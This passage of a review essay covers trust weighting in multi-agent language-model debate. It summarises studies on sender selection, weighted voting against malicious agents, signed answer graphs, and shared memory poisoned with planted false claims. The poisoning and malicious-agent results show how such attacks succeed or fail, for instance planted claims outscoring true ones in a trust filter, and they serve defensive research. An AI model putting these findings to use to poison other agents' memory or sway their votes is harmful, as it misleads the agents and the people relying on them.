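The same researchers also found that the Friedkin-Johnsen model describes how such agents change their minds better than the plain averaging rule, which had done no better than guessing in the experiment by Yazici and colleagues. The Friedkin-Johnsen model adds a constant pull towards each agent's starting belief. It accounted for between 85% and 98% of the variation in the agents' stated beliefs, depending on the language model and the task. When the researchers fitted it to the early rounds and used it to predict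 the last three, it still accounted for 77% to 97%. Every weight in it is zero or above, so these conversations gave no sign that agents were moving against one another, though nobody had given them a reason to.

### Choosing whom an agent hears

If every agent reads every message, the cost grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, so developers have a practical reason to cut links. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CortexDebate*, borrow a formula that management consultants use for trust between people:

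link score = credibility × reliability × intimacy ÷ self-orientation

Sun and colleagues chose a way to measure each term. Credibility is based on the size of the sender's model and the amount of text in its training data, and reliability on the sender's average confidence in its own answers. Intimacy is how much the two agents' answers have differed, because Sun and colleagues expect more from a debate between agents who disagree. Self-orientation is higher for agents that have taken part in fewer debates. An agent then receives messages only from neighbours whose scores are at least average, and the system sets the other links to 0.

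None of the four terms measures whether the sender has been right. At least one score is always average or better, so every agent listens to somebody, even if all its neighbours are unreliable.

Gou and Liu (2026), in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus*, do include a record of performance. Trust in a sender goes up when a checking program approves its reasoning and when it agrees with the majority. Each of six agents hears at most two others per round. The system picks senders with high trust and high confidence whose messages are relevant and take little compute to read. It also favours senders who disagree with the receiver, unlike O'Connor and Weatherall's model, in which doctors listen less to colleagues who disagree with them.

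Gou and Liu also say that a receiver should treat a message from a sender with low trust only as a possible counterexample to check, not as direct evidence. Suppose a distrusted agent objects that a calculation has dropped a minus sign. The receiver looks for the missing sign and corrects the calculation if the objection is right. Otherwise it keeps its answer, so it neither adopts the message nor inverts it. This requires the message to contain an argument, which can be sound whoever makes it. A bare "yes" or "no" would give the receiver nothing to check.

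It is unclear how much this rule contributed to the system's results, because Gou and Liu's experiments do not isolate it, and the prompt they print contains only an instruction to give more consideration to feedback from senders with higher weights. Without any trust weights, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, falls from 84.3% to 81.5%, or by about 8 questions in a sample of 300. Trust affects the choice of senders, the prompt and the final vote, and this comparison does not show which of these mattered.

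### Weighting the final vote

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, apply trust only after the agents have answered. Ten agents answer each question without discussion, and in some runs three of them are malicious. The system gives each agent a weight based on its past record and on a check of its current answer. It also limits the combined influence of agents that run on the same model, since they are likely to share mistakes. It then selects seven agents for a weighted vote.

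On competition mathematics problems with no attack, this system was right 66.75% of the time, compared with 59.25% for a plain majority vote. Under attack, it was right 61.95% of the time, compared with 54.37% for the best of seven alternatives, which essentially uses the counting rule for right and wrong reports. Results elsewhere were mixed. On programming tasks with no attack, the system scored 77.75%, below the 79.5% for a plain majority vote.

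The system scores an agent's work without access to the right answers. The score depends partly on how closely the answer agrees with the other agents' answers and partly on a small language model's assessment. The system therefore relies on most agents being sound.

| Experiment | Where trust acts | Accuracy with trust | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Label in the prompt | 60.7% | 58.5% |
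| Jin and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Label in the prompt | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| Jin and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B | Label in the prompt | 50.5% | 47.9% |
| Gou and Liu, GSM8K | Choice of senders, prompt and vote | 84.3% | 81.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, mathematics without attack | Vote | 66.75% | 59.25% |

The first four rows compare a system with and without its trust weights, and the gains are 1 to 3 percentage points. The last row compares two different systems, so its larger gain may come partly from the checks on current answers and the limits on similar agents. Jin and colleagues used small models for these results, and Gou and Liu used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is several years old, so gains of this size may not carry over to stronger models.

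### Negative links between answers

*Conflict-Aware Multi-Agent Reasoning via Signed Graph Modeling* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SIGMA that does have negative links, but between answers rather than agents. Several agents, usually three, answer a question independently. If they disagree, a language model judges whether each pair of answers support each other, contradict each other or have an unclear relation. A negative link means that two answers make incompatible claims. It doesn't indicate which answer is wrong or whether either agent is unreliable.

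SIGMA then groups compatible answers and picks one answer to represent each group. One representative challenges another, the other replies, and a final judge compares the evidence without counting the agents on each side. In one example, two agents chose B and one chose the correct answer, G. After the exchange, one of the two switched from B to G, and the system answered G. However, some agents abandoned correct answers when challenged.

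The system borrows the triangle test from structural balance, in which three mutual enemies form an unbalanced triangle. But it is normal for three different answers to a multiple-choice question to contradict one another, and ruling out one does not make the other two agree. He and colleagues sensibly treat an unbalanced triangle only as a reason to recheck a pair of answers, and they never infer the sign of one link from the signs of the other two.

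SIGMA averaged 89.37% across six benchmarks, compared with 88.53% for the best competing method. When He and colleagues treated contradictions as unclear relations instead, accuracy fell on both benchmarks they tried. All six benchmarks have answers that can be marked right or wrong. He and colleagues note that on open-ended tasks, two answers may differ because they offer complementary views rather than because one is wrong.

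*Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (Khan, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence for showing agents a conflict instead of settling it for them. Three agents answered questions using a shared memory that contained planted false claims. When claims conflicted, one version of the memory passed on only the top-ranked claim, while the other passed on all of them with their sources and trust scores. The researchers scored answers from 0 to 1 by how well their words matched the right answer. The average score was 0.116 when agents saw only the top-ranked claim and 0.456 when they saw all of them, and planted claims succeeded on 7 of the 122 questions instead of 22.

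A separate filter, which used trust scores to decide what could enter the memory, made answers worse by 0.075. It gave higher scores to claims about people and things already in the memory. Every planted claim fit that description, but only 53% of the true answers did, so the filter often scored a planted claim higher than a true claim about something new. It rejected only 3 claims but marked 123 existing ones as out of date, some of them true. Inverting claims with low scores would have made some of those true claims false.

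### The opposite of a paragraph

At the lowest possible trust, each of these systems weakens a message, leaves it out or sends it for checking. None of them inverts it, perhaps partly because most messages have no clear opposite.

Zhang and colleagues describe a problem that asks for the centre of a circle. The right answer is (3, -1), and three malicious agents say (3, 1). Even a listener who knows these agents always lie can rule out only (3, 1), unless they always make the same kind of change, such as dropping a minus sign.

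A long message is even harder to invert, because trust in the whole can differ from trust in its parts. Suppose every report from a bridge inspector contains ten claims, exactly one of them false. A system that scored whole reports would give the inspector a trust value of -1, because no report is entirely correct. But 90% of the claims are true, so each deserves a trust value of 0.8. Inverting a whole report means concluding only that at least one of its claims is false. A reader who instead reversed all ten claims would get nine wrong.

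Inversion makes more sense if someone first breaks the text into yes-or-no claims and keeps a separate trust value for each subject, as with the news outlet. Opinions can also have opposites. On the -3 to 3 scale that Yazici and colleagues used to score agents' texts, the opposite of 2 is -2. But reversing the score does not reverse the arguments in the text, so an agent told to oppose a distrusted neighbour would have to write new ones.

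A system can also use negative trust in a final vote. Suppose one agent with a trust value of 0.4 answers A, another with the same value answers B, and a habitual liar at -0.8 also answers A. If the system ignores the liar, the vote is tied. If it adds the liar's negative weight to A, the total for A is -0.4 and B wins. The system uses the liar's message to choose between answers that others have proposed, so nobody has to write the opposite of that message. But when there are many possible answers, the liar's weight should be much closer to 0.

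It is also unclear what a model would do with a negative weight in its prompt. The instructions in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* tell an agent to rank its neighbours and also to add up their weights. An agent could follow the ranking and treat a neighbour at -0.8 as the last one to listen to. It would invert that neighbour's message only if it added up the weights, because the neighbour's support would then count against an answer.

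Researchers could settle this by asking an agent yes-or-no questions on which it has no view. They would show it that a neighbour has been right once and wrong nine times, and then have the neighbour say "yes". By the counting rule, an agent that inverts the neighbour's message should put the probability of yes at about 17%. One that ignores the message should stay at 50%, and one swayed by the neighbour's wording will rise above that. The researchers would need to run the test with the record alone, with a trust value of -0.67, and with an explicit instruction to believe the opposite. An agent that inverts only in the last case can follow an instruction but has not inferred from the record that the neighbour's "yes" is evidence for "no".
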